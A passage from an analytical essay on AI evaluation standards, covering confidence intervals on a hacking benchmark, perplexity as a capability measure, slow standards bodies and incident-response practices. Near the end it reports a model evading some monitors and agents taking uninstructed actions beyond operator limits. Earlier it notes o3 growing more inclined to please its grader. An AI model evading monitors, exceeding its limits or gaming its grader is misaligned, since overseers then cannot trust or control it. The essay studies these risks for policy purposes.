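Here p is the observed rate (0.24), n is the number of tasks (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is 14.3 to 37.4 per cent. The limit of 30 per cent lies inside that range, so the test doesn't settle whether the model meets it. A model able to complete 35 per cent of such tasks would still complete 12 or fewer of the 50 in about one test in 15.

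The committee that writes the standard has to decide whether a model passes when its score is below 30 per cent but the interval around that score extends above it. If only the score counts, the model passes. If the whole interval must lie below 30 per cent, the model fails, and it would have needed to complete eight tasks or fewer to pass. A longer test could settle the matter. Sixty completed tasks out of 250 is also 24 per cent, but the interval is then 19.1 to 29.7 per cent. Experts would have to write 200 more tasks for that test.

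Running the same 50 tasks repeatedly would be cheaper, but it would only give a better estimate of how the model does on those 50, while the limit concerns hacking tasks of that kind in general. In February, NIST warned that common ways of reporting benchmark results mix up different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. It demonstrated a more careful statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks.

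Wilson's formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 50 tasks involved only five networks, with ten tasks on each, a model that couldn't get into one network would fail ten tasks at once, so the real uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

None of this is new to statisticians, but AI laboratories have been slow to adopt it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pointed out that evaluations are experiments and that the field had largely ignored how other sciences analyse theirs. Laboratories that report a range usually rely on the central limit theorem, which works well for large samples. In the example, it gives a range of 12.2 to 35.8 per cent, which makes the model look slightly safer. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues against using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are smaller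 than that, and ARC Evals' original set had only twelve tasks.

### Where the limit comes from

Even if the 24 per cent were measured perfectly, there would still need to be a reason for setting the limit at 30. ASME's engineers could calculate the pressure at which a boiler would burst and set the limit at a fifth of it. No comparable formula connects a score on hacking tasks to the chance that criminals will shut down a hospital.

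Uplift trials measure the extra ability people gain from a model, which is closer to the harm itself. On 24 November NIST published a draft on how to run them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and will take comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

Suppose a trial showed that a model raised the chance of a successful attack from one in 1,000 attempts to three in 1,000. With 200 attempts a year, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. A committee could argue sensibly about whether that was acceptable only if it knew roughly how often people would try, and nobody knows that for rare and terrible attacks. Any limit written today is therefore mostly a judgement, and the committee should publish its reasons so that others can correct them.

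### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a simpler measure, perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that developers use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Developers begin by pretraining a language model, which means training it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then

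perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

Pachocki thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

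Perplexity avoids some of the weaknesses of a hacking test. Developers can calculate it over millions of words, so the sampling error is tiny. It may also be a better threshold than computing power, which California's SB 53 uses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

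Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. The main objection is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models:

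| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. On a similar index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a limit based on loss would have missed about a year's progress. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3.

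Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to game, since a company can shift its loss by changing how it organises training or formats the test. Companies currently measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the losses themselves. An independent laboratory with a secret collection of text could fix much of this, but the measure would still miss the effects of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss might even encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, the stage in which o3 became more inclined to please its grader.

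In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same held for the leading private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a substantial slowdown, but much less than one would expect from the loss curves.

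Anthropic would rather combine several measures. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what worries people, but harder to define. If a model writes 1,000 lines of code and an engineer spends a day finding the one wrong line, two companies could easily disagree about how much of the work the model did. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators check the figures, but this would help only if the evaluators used the same definitions at every company.

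Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems about right. It is precise enough to standardise and useful for noticing a sudden jump, but it can't serve as a safety limit by itself.

### Slow standards and fast models

Formal standards take a long time to develop compared with the life of a model. Epoch AI lists four models that set successive records on its index between 12 September 2024 and 16 April 2025, an average of 72 days apart. At that rate, seven or eight new record-holders would appear during an 18-month ISO project, and about 15 during a 36-month one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about as close together. Progress has also accelerated, with the best score on the index rising almost twice as fast in the two years after spring 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI.

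Some parts of a standard stay useful when a new model comes out. A rule that a laboratory must report how many tasks it used and a confidence interval should last for decades, while a particular set of 50 hacking tasks might last six months. This is why Roberts and Ziosi would leave the newest test methods to faster organisations.

Late standards have already delayed the law in the European Union. CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the standards for high-risk uses of AI by April 2025 but missed that date. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, but still aimed to finish only by the end of 2026.

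The AI Act's duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI built into products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies had complained that they would face legal duties without standards to show them how to comply.

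The committee spent some of the delay deciding where ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the law, which improved the result. But these standards mostly cover fairly established subjects, such as risk management and record-keeping. A committee trying to agree on a test for deception would have much less existing work to draw on.

### Standardise now or wait

The boiler code supports standardising early, because engineers with a common rule could see how it worked in practice and correct its rough factor of safety. If five AI developers all use the same mediocre test for two years, researchers can find out which dangerous models it missed, but they can't compare the results if each developer uses its own test. Some deadlines will also arrive whether or not the science is ready. Auditors in Illinois, for example, will need something to audit against from 2028.

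European car tests show how a fixed test can go wrong. For years, the official carbon dioxide figures for new cars came from a laboratory test that manufacturers had learned to prepare for. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars emitted more on the road than in the test, by about 9 per cent in 2001 and about 42 per cent in 2015. The EU didn't begin to replace the test until 2017. Still, researchers could measure the growing gap only because every car had an official figure from the same test.

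An AI developer could learn to pass a fixed test quickly, perhaps within one training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to a proposal to turn parts of AI safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its setting. The paper compares AI with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Passing a test at the end is only part of the evidence that an engine is safe.

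A weak test does the most harm when it replaces better precautions. Suppose ten dangerous models come up for release, and developers would stop seven of them by taking the precaution of treating every new model with suspicion. A new standard test catches only five. Developers who add the test to their existing precautions still stop at least seven. If they drop those precautions because the test seems official, they stop five, and two more dangerous models reach the public.

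Whether to act now or wait therefore depends heavily on whether anyone will replace a weak test quickly. Nguyen and colleagues would require a new standards body to revise its methods regularly and to admit that its early results deserve only provisional confidence. A committee could go further and make every numerical limit expire after a year unless it renewed the limit with fresh evidence. But if an expired limit left no rule at all, developers that disliked the limit would have a reason to delay its renewal. It would be safer to treat any model near the old limit as dangerous until the committee had agreed on a new one.

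### Starting with procedures and reports

A compromise is to standardise how developers test, report and respond to problems, and leave most of the pass marks until later. NIST's recent guidance roughly follows this course. Its January draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers choosing a test for a stated purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, though it says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A laboratory that followed such practices in the worked example would explain why it chose those 50 tasks, what tools the model had and how uncertain the score of 24 per cent was. Readers could then compare the result with another laboratory's, but they would still have to decide whether 30 per cent was a sensible limit.

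In October, NIST, NSA and CISA went beyond testing with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents do something nobody told them to do. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, preserving evidence, shutting down the activity, strengthening containment before resuming, and notifying the government. Most of this comes from existing cybersecurity practice, so the agencies didn't have to wait for a science of frontier assessment. An auditor could check much of it without knowing how capable the model is.

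The document also defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. If companies used that definition, they could count incidents in the same way. After a few years, researchers could check whether models with better test scores caused fewer incidents. That would be some of the best evidence yet on which tests belong in a standard.

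However, procedures can become a formality. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a company produces safety documents that merely confirm a decision it has already made. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a developer could follow every NIST testing practice and still release a dangerous model if it reported the results properly. Somebody would therefore still need the power to object to the release.

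Continuous monitoring doesn't avoid the measurement problem either, because someone has to check that the monitors work. The October practices call for developers to validate them. An auditor might plant 100 forbidden actions in a model's records and find that the monitor catches 90. By Wilson's formula, the true detection rate is probably between 83 and 94 per cent. But people wrote the planted actions, and a model trying to avoid detection might hide its own much better. The auditor would also have to repeat the test for each new model, since GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some monitors.
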